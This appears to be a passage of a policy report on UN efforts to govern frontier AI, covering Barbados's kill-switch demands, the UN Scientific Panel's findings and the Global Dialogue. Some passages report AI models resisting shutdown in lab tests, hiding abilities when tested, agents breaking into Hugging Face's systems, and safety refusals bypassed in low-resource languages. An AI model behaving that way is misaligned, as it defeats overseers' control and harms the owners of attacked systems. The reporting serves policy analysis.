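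The bank could sue in Barbados, where it suffered the loss. If the lab had no assets there, the bank would have to ask an American court to enforce the judgment. State law governs most such requests, and the lab could argue that the Barbadian court never had jurisdiction over it. The bank could sue in California instead, but its legal costs might exceed a modest loss. A criminal case would be harder still, since hacking laws generally require that a person intended the act.

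Barbados could improve the bank's position by requiring AI suppliers to accept the authority of its courts and carry insurance that pays out locally. That would work only for companies that sell in Barbados, and the lab in this example might not, even though its agent reached the bank.

### The kill switch as a condition of sale

The same gap affects Mottley's other demand, for an emergency "kill switch". The attack on the bank came from a customer in Canada, so the agent would have carried on even if Barbados had blocked its own residents from using the lab's models. A kill switch controlled by the buyer helps when the buyer's own system goes wrong, for example if a payments agent the bank had bought began sending money to the wrong accounts.

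Mottley has a strong argument for such cases. A small state cannot inspect the developer or count on a foreign regulator to act within hours, so the power to stop the service may be the only protection it controls. That power is also easier to obtain before signing a contract than during a crisis. The demand is not extreme, since US lawmakers proposed in July 2026 letting their own government quickly order companies to turn off AI tools that may threaten the public, as Nation News' *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026) reported. An American order could reach further, though, because it could make a company in the United States stop a model at its source for users everywhere, while Barbados could only stop the service within its own territory.

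If a hospital, the customs office and several banks all rely on one foreign model, using the switch to stop a fault in one of them would interrupt the rest. The government might not know who relies on the model, because many companies build their products on another firm's model without saying so. A usable switch would therefore need an up-to-date list of where each model is in use, a way to disconnect one service at a time, and staff who had practised working without the model.

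Dependence also creates the opposite danger, that the supplier or its government can turn off the service. A country that has moved its public services onto a foreign model would have little defence. A careful buyer would ask for the right to stop the service itself and guaranteed notice before the supplier does. Suppliers may refuse such terms to a market as small as Barbados. CARICOM countries could bargain together, but they have only about 19 million people in total, over half of them in Haiti, one of the poorest countries in the Americas.

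Downloadable models are a problem for any kill switch. Once a bank has a copy on its own computers, the government cannot cut off the model through a supplier. It would have to order whoever runs the model to turn it off, which is feasible with a licensed bank but not with an anonymous criminal. A government could also misuse the switch politically by declaring an emergency and cutting off chatbots shortly before an election. Mottley herself worries about AI's effect on democracy, and her proposal would be safer if a judge had to review each use of the switch within days.

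### The worry about being left out

Many governments at the summit were as concerned about missing out on AI as about being harmed by it. Guterres listed stronger health systems and faster scientific discovery among the benefits, and the UN's preview of his speech also mentioned better hurricane forecasting, which matters a great deal to an Atlantic island. Brad Smith of Microsoft accepted that in some ways AI was "moving faster than the speed of safety", but argued that it needed to spread into everyday use more quickly, especially in the Global South.

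Microsoft sells AI services and would profit from faster diffusion, but the argument still has force where the alternative to an imperfect system is no service at all. A clinic without a doctor may do better with a chatbot that is usually right than with nothing, and patients are worse off for each year that officials spend making sure the system works. The argument is weaker where AI would replace a service that already works, such as a bank's payment system, because a hurried purchase puts that service at risk for a smaller gain.

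According to Tan, Mottley told the summit that safety and inclusion are inseparable. Most of the practical requests from Bridgetown support her view. The people who can test a model in Haitian Creole can also make it useful to those who speak the language, and a shared pool of chips can serve both purposes. But the two aims compete for money. A minister with one grant can buy AI subscriptions for every school or hire a team to check what the subscriptions deliver, and the subscriptions are easier to show to voters. Donors could ease that choice by setting aside part of each grant for testing.

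## The UN's scientific panel on AI

Governments have to agree on which dangers to test for before they can agree on common tests, and the UN created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to give them shared evidence. Guterres wants cooperation on frontier AI to build on the Panel's work, although its members had served for only nine months when he proposed the framework.

### Members and mandate

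The Panel's rules come from resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*. Member states adopted it without a vote on 26 August 2025. The Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity, not as representatives of a government or an employer.

The Secretary-General publishes an open call with selection criteria, and governments can nominate people. He then recommends 40 names to the General Assembly, which appoints them. He must consider candidates' expertise, region and gender, and their countries' level of technological development. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees are ineligible. The first call attracted more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific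 Panel*. The 40 members come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany. One member, Alvitta Ottley, is from Saint Kitts and Nevis, a Caribbean state smaller than Barbados.

Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could affect their impartiality, and members must keep doing so while they serve. But the resolution does not exclude company employees, require anyone to publish the disclosures, or specify when a member should stay out of a discussion. It is stricter about funding, since states, companies and foundations that give money to the Panel must do so publicly.

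The Panel must produce one summary report a year and may add thematic briefs. Its work must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it can tell governments what research shows about the likely effects of a choice but not which choice to make. Its mandate excludes military AI. The co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, present the annual report at the Global Dialogue and can brief the General Assembly up to twice a year.

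### The vote on the appointments

The Assembly appointed the members on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with two abstentions, according to the South Centre (2026), a research organisation of developing countries. The Associated Press reported that the United States and Paraguay voted against, while Ukraine and Tunisia abstained. China voted in favour, as did American allies in Europe and Asia. The other 72 member states did not vote, so about three-fifths of the membership voted in favour.

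The American delegate called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and competence, and said that AI governance was not for the UN to dictate. This is a weak objection to the Panel itself, which cannot dictate anything. It makes more sense as an objection to what could follow, because governments could base common rules on the Panel's findings. Nine months later, Guterres asked them to do roughly that.

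### The preliminary report

The Panel first met on 3 March 2026 and released its preliminary report on 1 July, so its members had less than four months to write it.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reviewed existing research and ran no tests of its own. Its report lists nearly 400 references and covers seven domains, including AI science, the economy and child safety. The report shows signs of haste. For example, the executive summary compares jobs in 2018 with those in 1945, but the body gives the earlier year as 1940 and specifies that the figure is for the United States.

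The Panel found that AI was advancing faster than people's ability to measure or govern it. On GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level science questions, the best score rose from 36% in 2023 to around 95%. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, it rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. Tests also become less useful when every leading model gets a nearly perfect score, because the results can't be used to tell which model is most capable.

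Some of the Panel's findings on risk are directly relevant to Guterres's proposal. In laboratory tests, models have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. As Bengio warned, models may also hide a dangerous ability when they recognise that they are being tested. The Panel concluded that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions. On cybersecurity, it reported that an AI model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 with the help of advanced models, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. The same ability helps attackers find flaws before anyone fixes them. The Panel relied for these examples on accounts published by Mozilla and by Anthropic, the AI company whose Mythos model found many of the flaws.

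The report's findings on safeguards are its strongest support for independent evaluation. Leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed certain risk thresholds, but they set the thresholds themselves and no outsider verifies them. They also design most of the safety tests, and government experts mainly see the data that developers choose to share. Without the kind of independent assessment that medicines and aircraft undergo, the Panel wrote, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill".

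The Panel claims broad consensus but does not expect any member to endorse every point. It attaches no confidence levels to individual findings, so it is hard to tell how sure the Panel is of each one. For example, readers cannot tell from the text whether nearly all the members or a bare majority accept the warning about losing control of AI agents.

The Panel could not say with confidence whether AI will raise productivity across whole economies, how it will affect jobs, or how much it raises the risk that private groups will make biological weapons. The last question matters most for the framework, because governments often name biological weapons as a reason to test frontier models. The Panel also counted over 40 types of governance instrument, from binding laws to codes of ethics, but found only thin evidence on how well they work, so it can tell governments much more about what might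 go wrong than about which precautions would prevent it.

### The Hugging Face incident

The Panel's first thematic brief, released on 21 September 2026, concerned AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating that summer and that broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the press release for the brief, attributes the incident partly to neglect of basic cybersecurity. The Panel's deeper worry was that the way developers now train agents can give them goals nobody intended, and that such agents may break safety rules on purpose and hide it. If so, better network security would have stopped this incident without fixing its cause. The Panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not find the uncertainty reassuring.

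Yoshua Bengio, the co-chair, said that researchers had long warned of three conditions for losing control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. He said all three had now come together in a real system, which in his view raised serious questions about how developers train agents. In July he had said that science could not guarantee that increasingly capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, as Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reported. In both statements he described the problem without backing a particular remedy, such as a treaty, a pause or an inspection body.

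The Panel's members held their second in-person meeting in Barbados, where Guterres presented his framework. The Panel's mandate prevents it from endorsing a policy, so their presence did not amount to support for the framework. Individual members may endorse policies in their own names.

### The brief on capacity and languages

The Panel released its second brief, on AI capacity, on 22 November, the day before the summit. Its main message was that a country does not need to build frontier models to benefit from AI. It can use existing systems, adapt openly available models or build its own, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). The Panel said that collecting and managing good local data brings the most reusable benefits but attracts the least investment. With such data, an open model and rented computing power, a country can adapt a language model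 at modest cost.

The Panel added that countries taking this path can "sidestep many AI risks". This is true of some risks, since a narrow system that detects eye disease in photographs cannot give bad legal advice. But avoiding frontier models at home does not protect a country's banks from agents run abroad. Open models also carry their own risk. The Panel's July report explained that adapting a model can weaken its safeguards, and that the original developer cannot see or stop misuse.

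The *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary by the UN Innovation Network, also mentions substantial gaps in AI performance in many underrepresented languages. Users can also bypass safety protections more easily in some languages with little digital text.

The preliminary report gives an example of poor performance in Tigrinya, a language with seven to nine million speakers in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Machine translation into or out of Tigrinya has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and a sentence about intravenous antibiotics into one about intravenous insecticides. A doctor who does not read Tigrinya would have no way to notice. The example concerns translation and does not show how often leading chatbots make such errors.

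Safety failures have a different cause: developers teach a model to refuse dangerous requests mainly by training it on examples, which are mostly in English. A model may therefore refuse a request in English but answer it in a language that its safety training barely covered. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges that most multilingual safety tests cover only 10 to 20 languages. This affects more people than the speakers of the neglected languages, because a criminal anywhere can use a translation program to put a request into whichever language works. Testing in small languages is therefore partly a global security measure, so wealthy countries have a selfish reason to pay for it.

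The preliminary report also estimates that over 1,000 languages have the social, economic, digital and data foundations for inclusion in AI systems but remain unserved. This is much smaller than the number of languages with poor or no AI support, since people speak more than 7,000 worldwide. The estimate comes from *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues, 2026), which examined AI resources for 6,003 languages. Anna Korhonen, who co-wrote the study, is also a Panel member. The estimate suggests where donors' money could have an effect soonest, but it does not mean that the other languages matter less.

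### What the Panel could give the framework

The Panel could most easily provide the shared terms that states need to compare incidents and test results, and it has already published some usable definitions. It says people have lost control of an autonomous AI system when they can no longer reliably steer, limit or stop it. It defines deception as systematically misleading people or other agents about a system's knowledge, plans or capabilities. Negotiators could save weeks of argument by copying these definitions into a text. They would still need to define a frontier model, because the Panel uses the term without saying which models qualify.

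The panel could also supply a list of risk categories, though it has not written one that would work unchanged. The seven domains in its report organise research, and one of them groups cyberattacks with the water consumption of data centres. A framework needs categories that each call for different tests and safeguards, such as help with biological weapons, attacks on computer systems, and loss of control over AI agents.

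The Panel could help most by providing evidence for thresholds, but this would also put the most strain on its mandate. CyberGym, for example, tests whether an AI agent can reproduce known vulnerabilities in real software. The Panel reported a success rate of 83.1% for the most advanced models in 2026, up from 22.6% a year earlier. If states wanted to require extra safeguards for any model that scores above 50%, the Panel could tell them how well the score predicts success in real attacks, and whether developers can train a model to do well on the test alone. It could also warn them that such a threshold would have covered no model in 2025 and the strongest ones a year later. The choice between a threshold of 50% and one of 80% depends on how much risk people are willing to accept in exchange for more capable AI. Science cannot settle that, and the resolution requires the Panel to leave it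 to governments.

The Panel concluded that evaluators should test the whole deployed system, including its tools, users and environment, because a model that is harmless in a chat window may be dangerous with access to a company's network. This finding would change the framework's design, since Guterres asked for independent evaluation of advanced AI *models*. If states take that literally, they could approve a model and miss the danger that arises when a customer connects it to a payment system.

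### Testing, access and compliance

The resolution gives the Panel the task of "synthesizing and analysing existing research", so testing models itself would exceed its mandate. It also lacks the means, because the General Assembly told the Secretary-General to support the Panel within existing resources, and anything more depends on voluntary contributions. The Assembly could change the mandate with a new resolution and provide a budget for testing. It would be cheaper for national AI safety institutes to send the Panel their results, which is already possible because the Panel may consult outside experts informally. If two institutes reached different conclusions about the same model, the Panel could explain why.

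The Panel has no power to make a company provide access to a model, and a non-binding Assembly resolution cannot give it that power. That would take a law in a country with authority over the developer, with or without a supporting treaty. Better access would help the Panel even if others did the testing. The Panel noted in its report that some methods for detecting dishonesty in a model examine its internal workings, which evaluators of a closed model can do only with the developer's permission.

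The Panel also cannot judge whether a company or state complies with the framework. UN News (2026) describes its role as "scientific rather than regulatory". To give it that power, states would first have to adopt commitments specific enough for someone to break. They would then have to authorise the Panel to investigate and reach findings, and write much stricter rules on conflicts of interest, since a member who works for an AI company could end up judging an employer or a competitor. Expanding the Panel's role this way would probably still be a mistake, because companies would tell it less if its findings could lead to penalties, and governments would fight harder over who sits on it. A separate inspection body could use the Panel's evidence without putting that evidence at risk.

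The Assembly may decide on the future of the Panel's terms of reference when it reviews the Global Digital Compact during the session that opens in September 2027. Guterres's deadline falls about two months into that session. Governments that want a larger role for the Panel could negotiate it alongside the framework, while those that dislike the framework could use the review to weaken the Panel.

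### The climate panel and the International AI Safety Report

The obvious model for the Panel is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, founded in 1988. Like the Panel, the IPCC assesses existing research and informs policy without prescribing it. But the IPCC's members are governments, and their delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line with the scientists. This is slow, and the last full assessment cycle took about eight years, but a government cannot easily dismiss a summary that its own delegates have approved. Governments choose the members of the UN's AI panel but do not approve its text, so the panel can publish within months, but any government can say that it never agreed to the text.

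The IPCC also labels its findings with terms such as "high confidence", which have agreed meanings. The AI panel could do the same without a change to its mandate, which would help anyone setting a threshold. The difference in access to evidence is harder to remove. Climate scientists can measure the atmosphere themselves, but much of the most important evidence about frontier models belongs to the companies that build them.

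Under the UN climate convention, expert teams separate from the IPCC review the emissions data that governments submit. The IPCC itself does not check whether countries keep their climate promises. This division is a useful precedent for keeping assessment and compliance apart in an AI framework.

Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible, while governments need assessments that take account of political realities. Bodies that fail to balance these needs lose their authority. The vote in February suggests that the AI panel's more immediate problem is political. Its most powerful opponent, the United States, has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI computing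 clusters, according to the panel's figures.

The *International AI Safety Report* is closer in subject to the UN panel. Governments commissioned the series at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, and Bengio chairs it. More than 100 experts contributed to the latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). Its advisory panel has one representative nominated by each of 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU. The report concentrates on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI and on ways to make it safer. The UN panel has a wider remit, which includes the uses of AI in farming and schools, and it answers to the General Assembly, where every member state has a vote.

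### Speed, independence and overlap

One complaint about the Panel is that an annual report is too slow for AI. The Panel wrote in July that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete had been doubling every four to seven months. By November the evaluator METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026). The Panel responds by publishing thematic briefs between annual reports, and the Hugging Face brief appeared within months of the incident. Briefs at that pace can inform a negotiation, but they are too slow for an emergency or for a decision about whether a company may release a model next week. The Panel also acknowledges a problem that faster publication cannot solve, which it calls the evidence dilemma: by the time there is clear evidence of a harm, it may be too late to prevent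 it.

The Panel's next annual report, due in time for the second Global Dialogue in May 2027, will be the last before Guterres's deadline. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) suggests that the Dialogue's co-chairs use the Panel's work as a "scientific compass" for their consultations. This would work best if governments told the Panel early which questions they needed answered. A request in April for evidence on a cybersecurity threshold would come too late for the report.

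One concern about the Panel's independence is industry influence. Joëlle Barral, a Google DeepMind executive, is a member, and the day after the Hugging Face brief came out, she and other members warned against apocalyptic talk about AI. She said that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to New Vision's *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026). Her employer has an interest in calmer regulators, but her point is also scientifically reasonable, and a panel without anyone from the leading laboratories would know less about their models. The public disagreement is mildly reassuring because it suggests that no single camp controls the members. The Panel would be more useful if it also recorded such disagreements in its reports.

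The other concern is that the Panel is too close to the UN. Guterres recommended all 40 members. In the preliminary report, the members wrote that his proposed AI fund "may help" and that a UN-based platform was "one promising option" for dialogue with developers. They also wrote that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems, which is hard to distinguish from a policy recommendation. The Panel can reply that the Assembly had to approve the members, that the UN did not control the content, and that the remarks about the fund and the platform are mild. Still, the US government already suspects that the UN wants to govern AI, and passages like these make that suspicion harder to dispel.

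The charge of overlap has some merit. The Panel cites the *International AI Safety Report* for two of its central points, the evidence dilemma and the dependence on developers' goodwill, and Bengio has a leading role in both projects. Governments should therefore not treat agreement between the two as independent confirmation. In its defence, the Panel points out that it is the only standing UN body with a mandate for regular scientific assessment of AI. That matters most to countries that had no part in commissioning the other report. A government in Africa or the Caribbean can question the Panel's co-chairs in the General Assembly, and it had a vote on the Panel's members.

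## The Global Dialogue on AI Governance

The Scientific Panel is not allowed to recommend policies, so governments need another place to decide what to do about its findings. The General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance for that discussion in August 2025, in the same resolution that set up the Panel. This was more than a year before Guterres asked for a framework, and the General Assembly gave the Dialogue very little power to write one.

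### What the resolution allows

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (resolution 79/325, 2025) opens the Dialogue to governments and "all relevant stakeholders", which in practice means companies, researchers, civil society groups and international organisations. Participants meet once a year for up to two days, alternately in Geneva and New York, alongside another UN conference. The programme must include government speeches, a presentation of the Panel's annual report and discussions by theme.

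The Assembly chose seven themes:

- safe, secure and trustworthy AI
- gaps in capacity between countries
- the social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications of AI
- the compatibility of different approaches to governance
- human rights
- transparency, accountability and human oversight
- open-source software, open data and open models

All six elements of the Bridgetown request would fit under these headings. The Assembly limited the Dialogue to civilian uses, so it would not cover military AI.

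The President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs for each session, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. They choose the main topics and afterwards write a summary of what they heard. The summary is the session's only formal outcome and is not binding.

The two-day session therefore cannot negotiate a text. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026), written for New York University's Center on International Cooperation, calls it a "non-negotiating format". But the Assembly told the co-chairs of the second Dialogue to hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance, and agreeing on wording is negotiation. "Understandings" suggests something looser than commitments, and "priority areas" could mean no more than a list of topics. But the Assembly defined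 neither term, so governments could use the consultations to agree that outsiders should test frontier models before release.

These consultations would also settle the role of AI companies, which Guterres left open. Companies could submit their views, and the co-chairs would have to take them into account, but only governments would agree on the text.

### The first session, in Geneva

Delegations from 163 countries came to Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. About 30 of the 193 member states sent no delegation, although Guterres told the opening session that 193 nations were taking part. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* puts attendance at more than 3,000 people, including over 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS),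 gives higher figures of more than 170 countries and 4,200 participants. Some of the difference may be due to people who registered but did not attend.

Guterres set out four priorities in his opening speech: safety, human rights, capacity and transparency. Under safety, according to the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, an automatic transcript, he asked for common baselines for frontier systems and for a pledge from companies to protect children. Companies that signed would run child-specific safety tests, with independent oversight, on any system a child can reach. They would also prevent their AI from generating sexual images of children and make sure it connects a child in distress to a human being.

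On human rights, Guterres said that machines may inform decisions in justice, healthcare and policing, but humans must make those decisions and answer for them. He called public investment in developing countries' AI capacity "a rounding error" compared with private investment in AI infrastructure, which approached half a trillion dollars in 2025. More than 20 governments had nominated centres for a UN-supported network to share training and knowledge.

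In July, Guterres used "transparency" to mean environmental reporting, whereas the Bridgetown list suggests safety disclosures. He wanted AI companies to publish the carbon, water and land footprint of their systems and to run every data centre on renewable energy by 2030. He explicitly requested independent oversight only for systems that children can use, then extended the request to advanced models in general in Bridgetown in November. Welcoming the July speech therefore does not commit a government to the November request.

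### What governments disagreed about

Governments had no text to argue over in Geneva, so their differences showed mainly in what they emphasised. The clearest evidence comes from the six months of consultations before the session, which drew over 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

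This matters because governments would be the ones to adopt the framework. Five of the six elements that Guterres listed in Bridgetown concern safety, and the sixth is support for countries that need help. If the ranking still holds, many governments will care most about that support, and negotiators who leave it until last may have little to offer in exchange for common testing.

The United States and the European Union differed over what AI governance is for. Tanner and colleagues report that the American speaker, White House adviser Katie Strickland, stressed adoption and economic growth. Roberto Viola of the European Commission emphasized independent scientific evidence that governments can trust, and warned them not to compete by lowering their standards. The two positions are partly compatible, since hospitals and banks may adopt AI sooner if they trust the tests. But they lead to different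 first steps, because a government that mainly wants faster adoption will see a new testing requirement as a delay.

Some support for common testing came from business. The United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* records that, on the second day, a panellist who works with AI companies argued that evaluation should be standardised, while rules on deployment should reflect the risks in each country and industry. Guterres later proposed a similar combination of common baselines and national variety, but one panellist does not represent the whole industry.

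### What the co-chairs recorded

UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of "emerging convergence" found by the co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia. They wrote that AI holds great promise if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access. They called for sustained investment to close divides in computing power, data and skills. They wanted human rights, and above all the protection of children, considered at every stage of an AI system's life. They also wrote that no government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and that the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

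None of the four areas includes common tests for frontier models, incident reporting or independent oversight of developers. Guterres had asked for common testing methods on the first morning, so the co-chairs knew about the idea. Governments did not necessarily oppose it, since many may have used their few minutes to talk about something else. But supporters of the framework cannot cite Geneva as evidence that governments had begun to agree on its central parts.

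### The 111 newcomers

In Bridgetown, Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the Geneva session had never before taken part in any discussion on AI, allAfrica reported. Taken literally, this is almost certainly wrong. If 163 countries attended, only 52 of them could have taken part in an earlier discussion, yet 86 countries had signed the New Delhi declaration on AI five months before. For the claim to be true, at least 34 of those signatories must have missed the Geneva session, but only about 30 UN members were absent.

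All member states could take part in the General Assembly's work on AI, including resolution 79/325, which it adopted without a vote. A year before the Geneva session, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's agency for digital technology, held a meeting on AI governance in the same city. In *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement*, Al Mesmar and Bouverot (2025) counted around 170 countries represented there. Their figure includes companies and academics, so some of those countries' governments may have been absent.

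Guterres's figure of 111 countries may be a later version of a count that was probably narrower at first. In 2024, his advisory body counted 118 countries that were absent from seven initiatives outside the UN, which is narrower than being absent from all discussion of AI. By January 2026, Camelli and de Mooij wrote that 118 countries "remain excluded" from existing international initiatives, without mentioning the seven. In July, Tammsaar told reporters that Guterres had once spoken to him of more than 100 countries with no involvement in AI affairs, and then referred to "107 of the 170 countries represented here". What those 107 had in common is unclear from the automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

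If so, the defensible claim is that 111 of the participating countries had not belonged to the main groups that write AI rules. Digital Watch's *AI Governance Dialogue* reports that a speaker at the ITU's 2025 meeting put it more carefully, saying that over 100 countries lacked a meaningful voice even though 170 were represented there. The weaker version still supports Guterres's argument for a universal forum, and critics could not refute it with simple arithmetic.

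### The route from the Dialogue to a framework

Governments could use the Dialogue to turn Guterres's request into an adopted text, but only some of the steps are scheduled.

| When | Step | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Before May 2027 | The co-chairs choose the second Dialogue's main topics | Required; including the framework is only possible |
| By May 2027 | The Scientific Panel completes its annual report | Scheduled |
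| 3–4 May 2027 | Governments and others meet in New York for the second Dialogue | Scheduled |
| During 2027 | Governments hold consultations on common understandings | Required, with no fixed date; agreement on the framework is only possible |
| September 2027 to September 2028 | The General Assembly reviews the Global Digital Compact | Scheduled for this session, with no date in the resolution |
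| At any time | The General Assembly adopts a resolution on the framework | Only possible |

The new co-chairs, Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea, will make the first decision. The President of the General Assembly appointed them on 16 October 2026, five weeks before Guterres made his request, so they have no instruction to work on the framework. They do have reasons to be interested, since Williams represents one of the small Caribbean states that the Bridgetown summit largely focused on, and South Korea hosted an international AI safety summit in 2024. Any government that wants the framework on the agenda can ask them now.

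The consultations are the most important step because they are the only one where governments are supposed to agree on something. The resolution doesn't specify whether they should finish before or after the May session. Finishing before it would let ministers endorse a result in New York, but governments would have to work without the Panel's new report for most of the consultations. Finishing in the summer would let them use the report and still leave time before Guterres's deadline in late November.

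The General Assembly assigned the Compact review to its eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027. Tanner and colleagues are therefore mistaken in writing that the review coincides with the May session. Holding it after May also makes sense, since the common understandings are meant to be an input to the review. But a General Assembly session lasts a year, so the review could take place in 2028. Governments might then settle the content of a framework on time and still have to wait months for the review to take it up.

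Governments would not have to wait if they used a separate resolution. A state or group of states can put a draft to the Assembly at almost any point, and the Assembly can adopt it by majority if consensus fails. Governments would need a resolution anyway to give a UN body new tasks or a budget, because common understandings cannot do that. Spain and Costa Rica led the talks that produced resolution 79/325, and two other countries could do the same for the framework. They could also skip the Dialogue and ask the Assembly to create a working group with months to negotiate instead of two days. That would start a new argument over whether the UN should have such a group at all, whereas governments have already accepted the consultations.

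The resolution does not provide for the Dialogue to consider a treaty. In July, The Stack, a technology news site, saw signs that UN leaders would push for the Dialogue's May session to start considering one, but Gill has since said that the framework is not a treaty.

The Dialogue's future is also uncertain. Participants in a policy discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues noted that its current mandate covers only one more session. The Assembly decided on annual sessions, but it named places only for 2026 and 2027 and left the decision on whether to continue the terms to the Compact review. The framework's tests would need regular revision, so if the Dialogue lapsed after New York, governments would have to find another forum for that work.

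### The New York University roadmap

A detailed design for such a text existed by January 2026, ten months before the Bridgetown summit. In a paper funded by Norway, Camelli and de Mooij proposed that governments use the first two Dialogues to prepare a Global AI Governance Roadmap. The Roadmap would be a single instrument with six annexes, organised around managing AI's risks, sharing its rewards and aligning national rules.

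Annex I is a common framework for evaluating frontier models, which regulators would develop with the Scientific Panel. It would contain shared risk categories, basic transparency requirements and disclosure thresholds, presumably the points at which a developer has to report what it has found. The other annexes would cover:

- the integrity of information, including safeguards for elections (Annex II)
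- access to computing power, data and skills, possibly with a voluntary trust fund (Annex III)
- governments' own use of AI, including how they buy and audit it (Annex IV)
- minimum documentation and templates for recognising one another's rules (Annex V)
- options for coordinating the many bodies that work on AI (Annex VI)

Three of Guterres's six elements have close counterparts here. Annex I covers common testing, Annexes I and V cover transparency, and Annex III covers support. Annex V could be especially useful to a small state, which could accept documents that a developer has already prepared for a larger market.

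The match is weaker for shared safety measures, safeguards and oversight. Annex I covers how to test a model and what to disclose, rather than the protections a developer must add when a test goes badly. Annex VI compares a council, an inter-agency mechanism and an observatory as ways to coordinate institutions. No annex is devoted to checking whether developers keep their commitments. Guterres, in turn, left election safeguards and public procurement off his list. His request is narrower than the roadmap and would place more demands on companies.

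Combining so many subjects lets governments trade concessions. A government that mainly wants computing power could accept Annex I in return for Annex III, and the ranking from the consultations suggests that many would be open to this. But governments disagree deeply about what counts as disinformation, and a dispute over Annex II could hold up the work on testing. With a deadline of one year, it would be sensible to negotiate testing, oversight and support together and leave the rest for later.

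The proposal also has two procedural weaknesses. Camelli and de Mooij want governments to negotiate annexes in a process that they describe as non-negotiating, so the negotiations would have to take place in the consultations or under a new mandate. And they want regulators to develop the tests with the Panel, whose mandate covers only analysing existing research.

The paper's timetable has already slipped. The paper's hope was that the first Dialogue would structure the agenda and test the main assumptions. The co-chairs' four areas of convergence include neither a roadmap nor a framework for evaluation, so governments would begin close to where the paper had them starting in July 2026.

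### Legitimacy and general statements

The argument for taking the framework through the Dialogue is that only a forum open to every country can make rules that every country has reason to accept. Guterres made this argument in 2024, in GZERO Media's *Can the UN get the world to agree on AI safety?*: "Others have the power, others have the money, but not the legitimacy". Camelli and de Mooij concede that the G7 and the OECD can move faster on technical standards. But they point out that more than 150 countries have none of the powerful data centres used for AI, and that rules made by a small group would reflect the interests of the countries that have them.

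Legitimacy has practical value. Suppose a Kenyan regulator wants to refuse a foreign model because its developer has not allowed outside testing. If a group of rich countries had set the requirement, the developer could call it a trade barrier or someone else's rule. That objection would be harder to make if Kenya and the developer's own government had both helped write the standard. The Geneva session gave this argument some support. In the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised, more than one participant saw it as the first real chance for governments in the Global South to influence AI governance.

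Attendance alone does not ensure influence, however. CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* says that after the session, civil society groups asked for help with visas for participants from the Global South, more regional consultations and a share of developing countries' speaking slots. A small delegation may be able to attend a two-day meeting but lack the staff to follow months of consultations in New York, where the wording would be settled.

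Critics of universal forums argue that a text acceptable to everyone has little substance, and most of what came out of Geneva supports this view. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) summarised the result in its title, which names goals that hardly any government would oppose. Participants asked for a shift from abstract ethics to concrete implementation, and some in the discussion reported by Tanner and colleagues found the session abstract. Camelli and de Mooij had warned beforehand against two days of scripted national statements, yet the list of government speakers ran over into the second day.

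When a reporter in Geneva asked whether to expect anything concrete, López named the co-chairs' summary and a voluntary online hub where governments and others list their AI projects. The hub can help people find partners, but it puts no pressure on developers. Universal membership has not produced coordination even inside the UN. Officials told the session that 66 UN bodies were running 623 AI initiatives and that only 87 involved more than one body.

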